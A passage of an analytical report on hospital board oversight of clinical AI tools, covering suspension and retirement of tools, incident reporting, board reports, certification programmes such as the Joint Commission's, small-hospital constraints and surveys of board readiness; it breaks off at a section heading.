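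A sensible rule would let any clinician ignore a tool for their own patient, and let the tool's clinical owner or the senior clinician on duty suspend it across the hospital. The IT department needs instructions for switching it off at night, and the contract should let the hospital do this without the vendor. Restarting a tool should require more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken suspension usually does less damage than a mistaken restart. This depends on the tool, since switching off software that detects strokes could also lead to deaths.

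*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting one threshold for a warning and another for stopping. For the sepsis model, 60 or fewer correct alerts out of 368 could trigger an investigation. The hospital could suspend the model at once if clinicians trace a death to a missing alert, or if the feed of laboratory results breaks. Many problems call for a response between these two, such as restricting the tool to the wards where it still works.

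Staff also need a way to work without the tool. Nurses can return to checking vital signs against a paper score, if they still know how, and doctors can type their own notes. Working without the tool is harder for call centres. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tampa General has 61 AI applications with little appetite for pilots* reports that the Florida hospital's voice agent saved it from hiring 48 people. If the hospital had to suspend the agent, it would not have those 48 people to answer the phones. A fallback plan should specify how many calls the existing staff can take and which ones they will answer first.

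The person who suspends a tool should tell its users immediately, then the AI governance committee, the vendor and, if harm is possible, the patient safety team. Users come first because a nurse who does not know that the sepsis alerts are off may be reassured by the lack of alerts.

Before putting the tool back into use, the hospital has to find the cause of the problem. Retraining will not always fix it, since the fault may lie in a new laboratory code or a change in how staff use the tool. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), written by the platform's developers, describes one procedure. When a model breaches a limit, the platform's users test it again in silent mode. If that does not resolve the problem, they go back to an earlier version. Hospitals may not be able to go back to an earlier version when a vendor runs the model on its own servers,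 so they should ask about this before signing a contract.

Hospitals will withdraw some tools permanently. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends having a plan to remove a system safely if it fails or harms patients, or if the vendor goes out of business. If a hospital cannot monitor a tool that keeps learning from new data, the framework suggests approving it only for a short period, after which it must pass validation again.

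### Tools that hospitals have stopped

Michigan Medicine paused its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because nurses had reported a large rise in alerts, to a level that felt untenable, according to University of Michigan IHPI. Their complaints also prompted the study of 24 hospitals described earlier. Michigan Medicine could have detected the same problem by counting alerts per patient, without waiting to establish which alerts were correct.

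Pausing the alerts meant losing some useful warnings, because the model sometimes flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. The hospital had to weigh those warnings against the attention that false alarms took from nurses during a pandemic. The hospital was probably right to pause the alerts, but one with fewer patients and more nurses might reasonably have kept them on.

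Health systems have been more open about tools they dropped for business reasons. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before it went live because installing it was far more complex than FMOL had been told, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant meant to guide patients to care. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, adds AI cameras for detecting falls at Renown in Nevada, and reports that technology leaders are dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own products made redundant. These cases show that hospitals can drop AI tools for business reasons, but they provide little evidence that hospitals stop unsafe tools that are popular and profitable.

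### Telling the board within 48 hours

The Ontario policy requires management to notify the board within 48 hours of confirming certain events. These include harm or a near miss attributable to AI, a regulator's inquiry, likely media coverage, widespread use of unapproved AI, and privacy breaches or financial losses above limits that the board sets. The first report can be incomplete. It gives the known facts, how many patients may be affected, what management has done and when the next update will come.

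The deadline for giving notice runs from when management confirms the event, so a slow investigation can delay the notice for weeks. Confirmation may be especially slow when it is unclear whether AI caused the harm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) gives the example of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the device's first three years on the market. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured.

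The increase does not prove that AI was responsible. FDA reports can be incomplete and are not designed to establish causes, and surgeons may have been using the device more. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, says no credible evidence links the AI to injuries. But a hospital that waited for the question to be settled would have told its board nothing for years. It would be better to start the 48-hour period when a serious injury occurs and a clinician reasonably suspects that an AI tool contributed.

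Near misses need a narrower rule. Read literally, the policy could require a notice every time a doctor corrected a dangerous mistake in a draft note, which might happen daily in a large hospital. Directors would soon stop reading the notices. The board could ask for immediate notice only of near misses that might have caused death or lasting injury, or that suggest many patients are at risk. The regular report to the board could include a count of the others.

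A recall should also prompt a hospital to check whether it owns the product, which it can do quickly if its AI inventory is accurate. Reuters cites research that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That share was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, so hospitals have good reason to watch new devices most closely in their first year.

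### What a board report should contain

Watts and colleagues propose a report to the board or a board committee every six months and a fuller one to the board each year. The six-monthly report covers the tools in use, safety and privacy, dependence on vendors, the state of the hospital's controls, and value and staff training. An executive is responsible for each area and compares it with the previous period. Before each report, the AI governance committee must confirm that the inventory used for it is complete.

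Their templates would produce a long document. Directors who have a few hours to oversee the whole hospital could read one page first, with the rest attached. The example entries below are invented.

| Item | What directors need | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions requested | The choice, its cost and management's advice | Fund two more call reviewers, or limit the telephone agent to appointments |
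| Inventory by risk tier | Totals and changes since the last report | 84 tools: 52 in Tier 1, 24 in Tier 2, 7 in Tier 3, 1 in Tier 4; 13 added |
| Limits breached | The limit, the result, how long the breach lasted and the response | Sepsis model: 58 of 368 alerts correct, minimum 61; found after four weeks and retuned |
| Incidents | Harm and near misses, with the number of patients affected | One patient harmed, five near misses; one case still under investigation |
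| Overdue reviews | Which tools, how late and who is responsible | Four Tier 2 tools; the oldest review is five months late |
| Tools stopped | Why, for how long and what staff did instead | One suspended for nine days, two retired |

Decisions come first in the report because only the board can make them. Overdue reviews should have their own row, since a tool that nobody has checked will have no breaches to report. A director who sees no breaches and many late reviews should conclude that management does not know how well the tools are working. Directors may also want to ask about an empty "tools stopped" row if the hospital has had dozens of tools for several years.

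### What averages and counts can hide

A six-month average can conceal a short, serious failure. Suppose a telephone agent normally mishandles 0.1% of calls, but a faulty update raises this to 5% for one week. The six-month average would be about 0.3%, within a limit of 0.5%. At 140,000 calls a month, the agent would mishandle about 1,600 calls that week. Reporting the worst week alongside the average would expose the problem.

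Averages can hide differences between patients in the same way. If a sepsis model catches 60% of cases in most patients but only 40% in a group that accounts for a tenth of cases, it catches 58% overall. Directors could easily mistake the two-point difference for chance variation. Similarly, the fifth version of Hyperscribe had a median score of 95%, but a quarter of its notes scored 81% or less. The report should include the worst-performing group or the lowest quarter of results, with the number of cases behind each figure.

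Counts of pilots and products show how active a hospital is. Tampa General measures its progress by adoption, and its 61 applications help put it in the top tenth of its peers on benchmarks from Epic and the research firm Gartner. Its voice agent had about six minutes of downtime after launch, but an agent can be available all day and still give callers wrong information. The hospital's registry also tracks how it monitors each application. A board would learn more from the results of that monitoring than from the number of applications.

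A count of incidents is also ambiguous. If reports rise from five to 20, the tools may be getting worse, staff may be using them more, or a new reporting form may be prompting more reports. Directors can ask for the number of incidents per 10,000 uses and how many caused harm. They should be careful about rewarding managers for a low total, because the easiest way to reduce it is to discourage reporting.

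### Sharing incidents between hospitals

Some faults are too rare for one hospital to recognise. Suppose that an ambient documentation tool puts one patient's information in another's note once in 200,000 visits. A hospital with 50,000 visits a year would see this about once in four years and might blame the doctor. If forty such hospitals pooled their reports, they would see about ten cases a year, enough for someone to notice the pattern.

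The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommend this kind of sharing. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, advises hospitals to match their monitoring to risk and asks them to record AI problems in their existing incident systems. Hospitals can then send details to an independent body without identifying the patient or revealing the hospital's identity to outsiders. One option is a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects and analyses confidential reports. Federal law generally keeps such reports out of malpractice suits, which should make hospitals more willing to describe their mistakes.

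In August 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, opened its confidential reporting network to errors involving AI (ECRI, 2026). Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, regulators and other hospitals. ECRI says that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

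ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey was small and cannot give a national rate, but it suggests that any voluntary reporting system will miss many incidents, because people whose job is to find errors often could not tell whether AI had made one.

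Hospitals could reduce that uncertainty by adding a question about AI to their ordinary incident form and having the system fill in the tool's name and version. Shared reports would still not show which product is safest, because a widely used tool will generate more reports than a rarely used one. They are more useful for helping a hospital decide what to look for in its own records.

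## Certification standards and smaller hospitals

Since 2025, several American organisations have published standards for governing AI, which hospitals can use instead of writing all their own rules. Some of these organisations now assess health systems and companies for certification. The programmes are voluntary. A board can use them to look for gaps in management's process, but following them takes staff and money that many small hospitals lack.

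### What each kind of standard can compel

Accreditation means that an outside body has judged a whole organisation to meet that body's standards. The federal government relies on the Joint Commission's accreditation when deciding which hospitals can take part in Medicare, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. Accreditation standards have force because a hospital that lost its accreditation would have to satisfy another accreditor or state inspectors to keep its Medicare payments.

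Certification usually covers a single activity, such as stroke care. A hospital that loses a certificate can no longer advertise it, but Medicare continues to pay the hospital. Guidance is weaker still, since nobody inspects hospitals to see whether they follow it.

The Joint Commission has issued guidance on AI and introduced a certification. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (JAMA, December 2025), Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen noted that the Commission had not yet made the guidance part of accreditation. If it does, most hospitals will have to comply, so boards have more reason to watch for that change than for any new certificate.

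### The September 2025 guidance

The Joint Commission wrote its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose 3,000 members include health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. The two organisations drew on a survey of accredited hospitals and on existing frameworks, including one from the federal standards agency NIST. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

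1. Policies and governance: a formal group oversees AI tools, and someone with technical expertise leads the work.
2. Privacy and transparency: the hospital protects patients' data and tells them, when appropriate, about AI that affects their care.
3. Data security: the hospital encrypts data, controls access and limits by contract what vendors can do with the data.
4. Quality monitoring: staff check tools regularly, and most often those that inform clinical decisions.
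5. Incident reporting: the hospital shares AI safety events confidentially with an independent body.
6. Risk and bias assessment: the hospital asks vendors how they tested for bias and looks for it in its own results.
7. Education and training: staff learn how to use each tool and what its limits are.

The American guidance covers boards only briefly. Hospitals should have a way to keep the governing body regularly "updated on uses, outcomes, and potential adverse events", but the guidance does not define "regularly" or describe what an update should contain. A hospital could arguably comply with one slide a year, whereas Ontario's sample policy calls for a report every six months and notice of serious events within 48 hours. The American guidance also gives directors nothing to approve and no limits to set. Its training section covers clinicians and other staff but not directors, who may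 therefore be unable to interpret the updates they receive.

Under the guidance, patients should also be told about AI "when appropriate" and give consent where "relevant", which leaves each hospital to decide when these conditions apply. Palmieri and colleagues point out that doctors do not normally tell patients which scalpel they will use, and ask whether every radiologist's report now needs a disclaimer about AI.

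### The certification and its first holder

The Joint Commission opened its certification on June 1, 2026. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and evaluation, and transparency and training, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026). Applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports.

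Certification is not an endorsement of any AI product. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the Joint Commission also does not judge whether a hospital has chosen appropriate uses for AI. A certified hospital could therefore be running a sepsis model as weak as the one Michigan tested in 2021. The argument for certifying the process is that a sound one should eventually expose such a model, but patients should not read the certificate as an assessment of the tools.

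Applicants must already have processes for responsible use, data protection and monitoring. In a system with several hospitals or physician groups, one part of the organisation must govern AI for all of them. Applicants must also take part in reporting AI safety events, although the guidance made this reporting voluntary.

Hackensack Meridian Health, an 18-hospital system in New Jersey, earned the first certificate in late July after a process of about three weeks. The Joint Commission specified whom it wanted to interview and which tools on the inventory it needed to assess. Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, told TechTarget that the surveyor examined how the system evaluated tools and scored their risks. The surveyor also asked about data protection. Hackensack Meridian's contracts stop vendors from using patients' data for their own benefit unless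 they show that this would improve its patients' care.

Choosing tools from an inventory is a good way to check whether the hospital followed its own procedure for them, but it is unlikely to uncover tools that nobody listed, such as a transcription app on a doctor's phone.

Klein suggests that applicants score clinicians' concerns about a tool, with zero for no concern, two for a moderate one and three for a serious one, and then add up the scores. But two moderate concerns would total four and outrank a single serious one, even if the serious one was that the tool could kill someone. A hospital using this method should also look at the highest individual score.

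The three weeks do not include preparation. BENZAIT, a New Orleans consultancy, helped an unnamed client become the first certified system, according to Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification*. For four years, the client had used its governance framework, which required each proposed tool to have an executive sponsor, a case for its value and a risk assessment across 12 areas. BENZAIT assembled evidence for each of the Joint Commission's standards and helped align existing procedures with them.

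The preparation changed the written procedures, which now cover what patients should be told, how staff monitor tools and how they report safety problems. They also set training and reporting requirements for staff and the board, and create separate reviews for generative AI and AI agents. This is the best sign so far that certification can improve what directors receive, although it comes from a firm that sells help with AI governance and planned to launch AI governance software in late 2026. A small hospital starting without such a framework would have far more than three weeks of work to do.

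### URAC and ANSI/HSI 2800

URAC, another nonprofit accreditor, launched an AI accreditation programme in 2025 for both users and developers. Hospitals do not need this accreditation to receive Medicare payments, and URAC states that it does not certify compliance with the law.

Health systems submit plans for managing and testing their AI tools and for training staff, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. The standards listed in Griffin's (2026) *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* include an annual evaluation of the management plan, a check that each tool suits the patients it will be used on, and a business continuity plan. A continuity plan would be useful to a hospital whose call centre depends on an AI agent. The leadership standards cover clinical, technical and ethical leaders, but none of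 the standards mentions the board in its title.

No hospital was among the first organisations to earn the accreditation. URAC (2026) named the specialty pharmacy SandsRx and two technology companies. TimelyCare (2026), which provides virtual care to students, announced an accreditation that runs until August 2029. At Inova's pace of 12 new AI features a month, a health system would add more than 430 during a three-year accreditation term. The annual evaluation should pick up some of the changes, but an old certificate will provide little evidence about the newest tools.

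URAC's standards for developers may matter more to a small hospital than its standards for users. They cover testing before release, drift, and disclosure of a product's limitations. A hospital that cannot test a tool thoroughly could prefer a vendor that has passed this review. It would still need results for the product, because URAC assesses the developer's process.

The Healthcare Standards Institute (HSI) gives the board a more prominent place in its standard, ANSI/HSI 2800:2025, which became an American National Standard on December 17, 2025. This designation means that HSI developed the standard under American National Standards Institute rules, which require a fair process and broad agreement, but it does not make the standard law. HSI says the standard calls for the board to oversee AI throughout the organisation and for the chief executive to be accountable for it. The standard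 also addresses patient consent, ways to opt out, and routes for escalating problems.

| | Joint Commission certification | URAC accreditation | ANSI/HSI 2800:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Healthcare organisations | Users and developers of AI | Healthcare organisations and their vendors |
| Main subject | AI governance in five areas | Plans for management, testing and training | Accountability across a tool's whole life |
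| Board's role | Receives regular updates, under the 2025 guidance | Not named in any standard's title | Oversees AI |
| Named executives | A leader with technical expertise, under the guidance | Clinical, technical and ethical leaders | Chief executive |

American boards are already legally responsible for their hospitals, so naming them in a standard adds little to their formal duties. The mention could still help a director who wants AI on the agenda but meets resistance from management. HSI encourages health systems to expect their vendors to be certified to its standard, and it offers support with implementation, so it stands to gain if hospitals come to see the standard as necessary.

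The American College of Radiology has announced an accreditation programme that will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A specialist programme could examine imaging tools more closely than a general one, but a small hospital might have to gather much the same evidence for several accreditors.

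### Do certified hospitals have fewer AI failures?

It is too early to tell whether certification reduces errors or harm. The first Joint Commission certificate is little more than four months old, and Hackensack Meridian Health's announcement describes what the surveyors evaluated but gives no figures on either.

A convincing study would need many more certified hospitals. Suppose that hospitals without a certificate have an average of two serious AI incidents a year, and certified ones have 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a year, with a 5% risk of a false positive, researchers would need roughly:

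**hospitals in each group = 7.85 × (2 + 1.5) ÷ (2 − 1.5)² ≈ 110**

The incident rates are invented, and the formula assumes that incidents occur independently. Hackensack Meridian's 18 hospitals are too few, and they provide less information than 18 unrelated hospitals would because one faulty tool could affect all of them.

Hospitals that already have good governance are likely to apply for certification first, so certified hospitals might have fewer failures even if certification did nothing. But they may appear to have more because they have to report AI incidents. Researchers could avoid the reporting problem by having the same reviewers look for AI errors in a random sample of charts from certified and uncertified hospitals.

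Until someone does this, a board can treat the certificate as evidence that an outsider has examined management's process, but not as a reason to ask for fewer results.

### Why small hospitals struggle

Palmieri and colleagues think the guidance will require substantial new spending. A hospital needs executives who understand AI, a committee with several kinds of expertise, and staff who can measure errors and bias over time. By their count, nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They expect such hospitals to buy finished products and trust the vendor's assurances, because the hospitals may lack the means for an independent bias audit.

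They cite research showing that 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. The 2024 survey described earlier suggests that more hospitals now do both.

Their other objection is that thousands of hospitals will repeat the same work. State agencies license doctors, so each hospital does not have to assess from scratch whether a doctor is competent to practise. No such agency licenses AI tools. The FDA concentrates its enforcement on AI that works without a physician in the loop, and would need a much larger budget to cover the rest.

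The time a central body could save depends on how much of the testing is the same at every hospital. If each of the 731 hospitals using the second version of Epic's sepsis model spent 100 hours evaluating it, they would spend 73,100 hours in total, or about 38 years of one person's full-time work. If a central body could do 60 of those 100 hours once for everyone, the total would fall to about 29,300. These hours are assumptions. A large part of the remaining work would be hard to centralise, because each hospital would still have to choose its own alert threshold and find out whether the nurses on each ward have time to respond.

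The licensing comparison also supports some local work. Even when a doctor is licensed, a hospital checks the doctor's record and decides which procedures he or she can perform there.

Even a small hospital with plenty of money would have too few patients to monitor some tools alone. If a hospital has 600 admissions a year and its sepsis model flags 18% of them, as the first version of Epic's did at Michigan, it will have 108 flagged patients a year. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of alerts that are correct, reviewers need a sample of 368, as calculated earlier. Even if they checked every flagged patient, that would take almost three and a half years. Small hospitals can still find obvious faults, but to detect gradual drift they have to pool their results or rely on someone who does.

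The guidance may also affect a hospital that ignores it, because courts could treat it as evidence of responsible use, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. Palmieri and colleagues expect that a doctor being sued could cite the guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. A small hospital could then be blamed for not meeting a standard it could not afford, though courts may take its resources into account.

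Copying a large hospital's policy is risky for a smaller hospital. If the policy requires monthly bias audits and nobody does them, a plaintiff can show that the hospital broke its own rules. A shorter policy that staff follow would be easier to defend and probably protect patients better.

### Ways to share the work

The Joint Commission and CHAI tried to make their guidance fit hospitals of different sizes. Hospitals can oversee AI through their existing quality, safety and compliance structures rather than a new committee, and the person leading that oversight should have AI expertise only "if available". They can also check administrative tools less often than clinical ones. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, describes a certification that the Joint Commission designed for organisations as small as rural clinics. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI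 Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists critical access hospitals, a federal category of small rural hospital, among those the certification is meant to recognise.

Flexibility makes the guidance practical for smaller hospitals, but it also makes compliance less informative. If a hospital can meet the standard with two people and an annual review, its certificate means something different from Hackensack Meridian's.

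The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has public playbooks that save hospitals some of the drafting. CHAI (2026) published them on May 27 after workshops and consultation with more than 100 healthcare organisations. They cover eight areas, from AI policy and risk assessment to managing vendors, with basic controls and examples for each, and provide a framework for meeting the Joint Commission's certification standards. CHAI suggests that hospitals start their policy work by listing the tools they use, then draft rules for acceptable use, make someone responsible for the policy and arrange a yearly review.

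A small hospital could take these first steps in weeks without hiring anyone. In CHAI's announcement, Chandra Beasley, who runs IT for an association of community health centres in South Carolina, praised the playbooks for reflecting limited staff and shared services. But a hospital cannot tell from a template whether a tool works on its patients.

Vendors could do more of the monitoring. Under the guidance, the EHR supplier or another vendor can do it, and the hospital should settle who is responsible before signing the contract. An EHR developer can combine results from hundreds of hospitals, which would solve the problem of a small hospital having too few cases. But the vendor would be assessing its own product, and Epic's figures for its first sepsis model proved too optimistic at Michigan. A small hospital can reduce this risk by asking for results from similar hospitals, including the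 number of cases, and by checking a sample of the charts behind its local figures.

CHAI has also proposed private assurance laboratories that would test algorithms so that hospitals could rely on the results. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Biden administration favoured this approach and the Trump administration opposes it. The concern is that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and effectively become a regulator.

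That concern is reasonable. CHAI's members include companies that develop health AI, and a large company can pay for testing more easily than a start-up can. But the present arrangement also favours large vendors, because a hospital with no independent evidence is likely to choose a familiar name or whatever its EHR supplier offers. Laboratories would be easier to trust if they published their methods and did not depend on the developers for money. A federal agency could do the testing instead, if Congress paid for it.

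### North Country Hospital

North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, shows how much a small hospital can do without a laboratory or a data science team. It is a critical access hospital, 45 minutes from the next hospital and nearly two hours from the nearest one with advanced specialist care. The account of its work is a sponsored article in an AHA publication for trustees, written by Jed Batchelder, the principal of a consultancy that advises hospitals on governance, and Andrea Dale, a doctor who co-chairs the hospital's AI committee. Both have reasons to present the committee favourably.

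The committee grew out of a question about patients' consent to an AI scribe. Its members come from clinical care, IT, operations, compliance and medical ethics. Some were enthusiastic about AI, while others had barely used it. Batchelder and Dale found the newcomers useful because they asked how a tool would work in a real clinic and what could go wrong.

A department that wants a tool fills in a form stating the problem, the expected benefit, the data involved, the cost and who will be responsible. The vendor answers a questionnaire about validation, security, bias testing and drift prevention. The committee then makes a written recommendation to approve, conditionally approve or defer the tool. Batchelder and Dale do not mention rejection, and a deferred tool may be resubmitted repeatedly.

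Administrative tools can qualify for a fast track if they are not used for diagnosis, clinical decision support or other direct care decisions. This saves a small committee's time, but it could let through a scheduling agent that gives urgent patients late appointments.

Before a tool goes live, staff complete training and confirm that its data are secure. The person responsible for the tool then reports results to the committee, which re-evaluates it every year and after major upgrades. The board receives updates through the hospital's existing executive and clinical reporting channels. This is sensible for a small board, provided someone decides in advance which problems must be reported to it.

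North Country's example addresses only part of the JAMA critique. It suggests that a hospital without a chief AI officer can set up a form, a questionnaire and a committee of existing staff, but it does not show that the hospital can test AI independently. Most of the questionnaire relies on the vendor's own statements, and the article gives no figures for the number of tools reviewed, the hours spent or the errors found.

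The committee will soon have more to review, because North Country is installing Epic's EHR and expects to start using it in spring 2027. By then, Epic will have released many more AI features for clinical care and billing. The hospital could start with the few that address a problem it already has and leave the rest off. It should ask Epic for those features' results at other critical access hospitals, because it has too few patients to detect any but large faults on its own.

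## How ready hospital boards are

A hospital can have good procedures for approving and monitoring AI and still have a board that can't use the results. A board is ready to oversee AI if it meets five conditions, all of which an outsider could check: its directors know enough to interpret a report, have time to discuss it, receive accurate information, have assigned the work to someone, and are willing to refuse or stop a tool.

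| Part of readiness | What to check | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Directors can say what the riskiest tools do, whom they could harm and what limits apply | Only the chief information officer can explain |
| Time | Minutes show how long the board and its committees discussed AI last year | One presentation, with no discussion |
| Information | The latest report covers all tools, breached limits, incidents and overdue reviews | A count of pilots |
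| Assigned authority | A committee charter mentions AI, and a written rule says which decisions go to the board | Each committee thinks another is responsible |
| Willingness to refuse or stop | The board has sent back, restricted or stopped a tool, or has practised doing so | The minutes record only approvals |

No public survey appears to have measured all five parts of readiness at hospital boards. Surveys of boards' general habits suggest that most have little time for AI and little continuing education to prepare them for it. There is less evidence on boards' information and authority, and almost none on their willingness to refuse.

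### The AHA's survey of chief executives

The broadest source is the survey behind the American Hospital Association's *2025 National Governance Report* (2025). Between August and December 2024, the AHA emailed a questionnaire to the chief executives of 5,855 hospitals and health systems, and 18% replied. The report gives the number of replies as 1,059 in its summary and 1,055 in its description of the method.

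The low response rate matters more, because rural hospitals made up 44% of respondents but 34% of the hospitals surveyed, and for-profit hospitals made up only 8% of respondents but 27% of those surveyed. Respondents may also have described their boards generously, because boards usually appoint the chief executive. They replied before the share of hospitals using generative AI in their EHR nearly doubled in 2025.

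The American Hospital Association's *2024 AHA National Healthcare Governance Survey File Layout* (2025) shows that the survey mentioned AI only once, in a list of standing committees that also included quality, finance and cybersecurity. The AHA's free summaries leave out how many organisations had an AI committee, and non-members have to buy the full report. The figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because a health system such as Intermountain, which wrote AI into every board committee's charter, would have to answer that it had no AI committee.

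Freestanding hospital boards in the survey average nine members, five fewer than system and subsidiary boards. Most directors are between 51 and 70, and the share aged 71 or older is growing, according to SDAHO. More than a third of boards have no term limits, so they may rarely have a vacancy for someone with new skills. Only 18% of freestanding boards include a member from outside the hospital's service area, compared with 56% of system boards. A rural hospital that recruits only locally may struggle to find a director who has worked with AI.

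SDAHO also reports that 5% of boards include a nurse. The AHA asked how many voting members were nurses, so the 5% may instead be the share of directors who are nurses. Either way, few boards can ask one of their own members what it is like to receive an AI tool's alerts during a shift.

### Knowledge

In the American Hospital Association's survey, 81% of boards had a formal orientation for new directors. The association's *Creating Excellence in Hospital Oversight* reports that 93% of those orientations included a meeting with the chief executive or senior leaders, and 75% included a tour of the building. The questionnaire's list of possible topics did not include technology.

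Education after that is less common. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit health systems are falling short on governance capabilities, report warns* cites 2023 survey data in which 32% of boards required continuing education. In an earlier American Hospital Association survey, 61% of boards had no such requirement (AHA, 2022). Boards without a requirement may still offer education. System and subsidiary boards typically offer it every quarter and independent hospital boards once a year, most often as a compliance briefing.

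The 32% comes from *Falling Behind*, a report The Governance Institute released on April 27, 2026. It argues that health systems have grown larger and more complex faster than the boards that govern them. By its estimate, about 1,500 boards oversee $900 billion a year in patient revenue at nonprofit and public hospitals. They spend less than 10% of meeting time on educating directors and less than 0.01% of patient revenue on developing the board.

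That last figure would still pay for a lot of training. A hundredth of a percent of $900 billion is $90 million, or $60,000 per board. The Institute gives only an upper limit, though, so actual spending could be far lower. The limit on meeting time is more worrying. A board that meets for 20 hours a year would spend less than two hours on education across all subjects, including AI.

The Governance Institute sells education, assessments and advice to boards, and it released the report at its own conference for trustees. Its training figures are consistent with the AHA's, so its commercial interest is not reason enough to dismiss them. But the report's main claim, that governance has fallen behind operations, is an argument about boards in general. The published figures measure what boards spend and require, but not how well they oversee AI.

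Boards in other industries also report gaps in their knowledge of AI. Marks, Abrash and Probst, in *Governance of AI*, describe a Deloitte survey in which 66% of directors and executives said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey. In PwC's survey of corporate directors, *Governing what's next* (2026), 71% named AI as the skill their board most needed to strengthen. Hospital boards could be better or worse prepared, because their members are more often volunteers but many have years of practice at reading clinical results.

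Boards' experience with quality measures is useful for overseeing AI. In the AHA survey, 91% of boards used precise measures of clinical quality and 89% used measures of patient safety. A director who can follow infection rates can follow the share of a sepsis model's alerts that are correct. Most directors would still need to learn which AI figures can mislead, such as a very low override rate.

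### Time

A typical system board meets for 20 hours a year. If it spent a quarter to half of that time on active discussion, it would have five to ten hours of discussion. If a tenth of that were about AI, the directors would discuss AI for 30 to 60 minutes a year.

Directors also work outside meetings. On the American Health Law Association podcast, healthcare lawyer Michael Peregrine said directors spend a total of 300 to 350 hours a year on board work. That is six or seven hours a week, presumably mostly spent on committees and reading. He said the studies he sees agree on this range but did not name them, and it may describe corporate directors better than the volunteers on a small hospital's board. The AHA asked how long meetings last but not how many hours directors work in total. It found that members of 47% of system boards were spending more time on board work than three years earlier.

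The full board could make more time without meeting more often. SDAHO recommends a consent agenda, which lets directors approve routine items in a single vote but works only if they read the papers in advance. If this saved 15 minutes at each of four meetings a year, the board would gain an hour, enough to at least double the time for AI in the example above.

In Deloitte's survey of companies in general, a third of respondents were unhappy with how much time their board spent on AI. Seventeen percent said AI was on the agenda at every meeting, and 31% said it was not on the agenda at all.

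### Information

A board cannot receive a complete report if management has no complete list of AI tools. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and the software company Censinet. The survey found that 84% of health systems had some form of AI steering committee but only 10% had an automated inventory. A hospital can keep an accurate list by hand, so the 10% understates how many could report properly. In a separate article, Censinet, which sells software for this purpose, says 30% have an inventory covering the whole organisation.

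The most widely repeated figure on hospitals' AI records comes from *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), by the market research company Black Book Research. Of the 182 hospital leaders in the report, 22% were highly confident they could give a regulator or insurer a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days.

| Size of organisation | Leaders surveyed | High confidence | Low confidence |
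|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 facilities | 74 | 15% | 54% |
| 3–9 facilities | 71 | 21% | 43% |
| 10 or more, or academic | 37 | 34% | 28% |
| All | 182 | 22% | 44% |

Black Book surveyed these leaders between October 15 and November 8, 2025. In its release, it does not explain how it chose them, what share replied or what jobs they held. It refers to both 182 hospitals and 182 hospital leaders, so some leaders may have worked for the same organisation. It gives a 95% confidence level but no margin of error. The margin for a random sample would be about six percentage points, but Black Book describes its surveys as crowdsourced, and a margin of error does not account for bias in who chose to take part.

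Some of the percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of people. Of the 37 leaders of large systems, 34% were reported as highly confident, but 12 leaders would be 32% and 13 would be 35%. The 28% in the same row and the 43% in the row above have the same problem. Black Book may have weighted the answers or left out people who skipped the question, but it mentions neither in the release.

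The company has an interest in the result, since it used the release to promote its own guide to AI governance and urge boards to fund more governance. The survey still provides weak evidence that small hospitals feel less prepared than large ones, which fits what is known about their staffing. But it measured only executives' confidence. It did not test whether hospitals could produce an audit trail, or cover what boards receive.

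The finding has changed as others repeated it. Censinet writes that only 22% of hospitals say they "could produce a full 30-day AI audit trail". This omits the word "confidence", so the other 78% seem to have said they could not produce one, although 34% of the leaders reported neither high nor low confidence. Censinet also turns a 30-day deadline into a record covering 30 days, an ambiguity that began with Black Book's own headline.

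A board could test its own readiness by naming one clinical tool and giving management 30 days to provide the tool's version history, test results, approvals and incidents.

### Assigned authority

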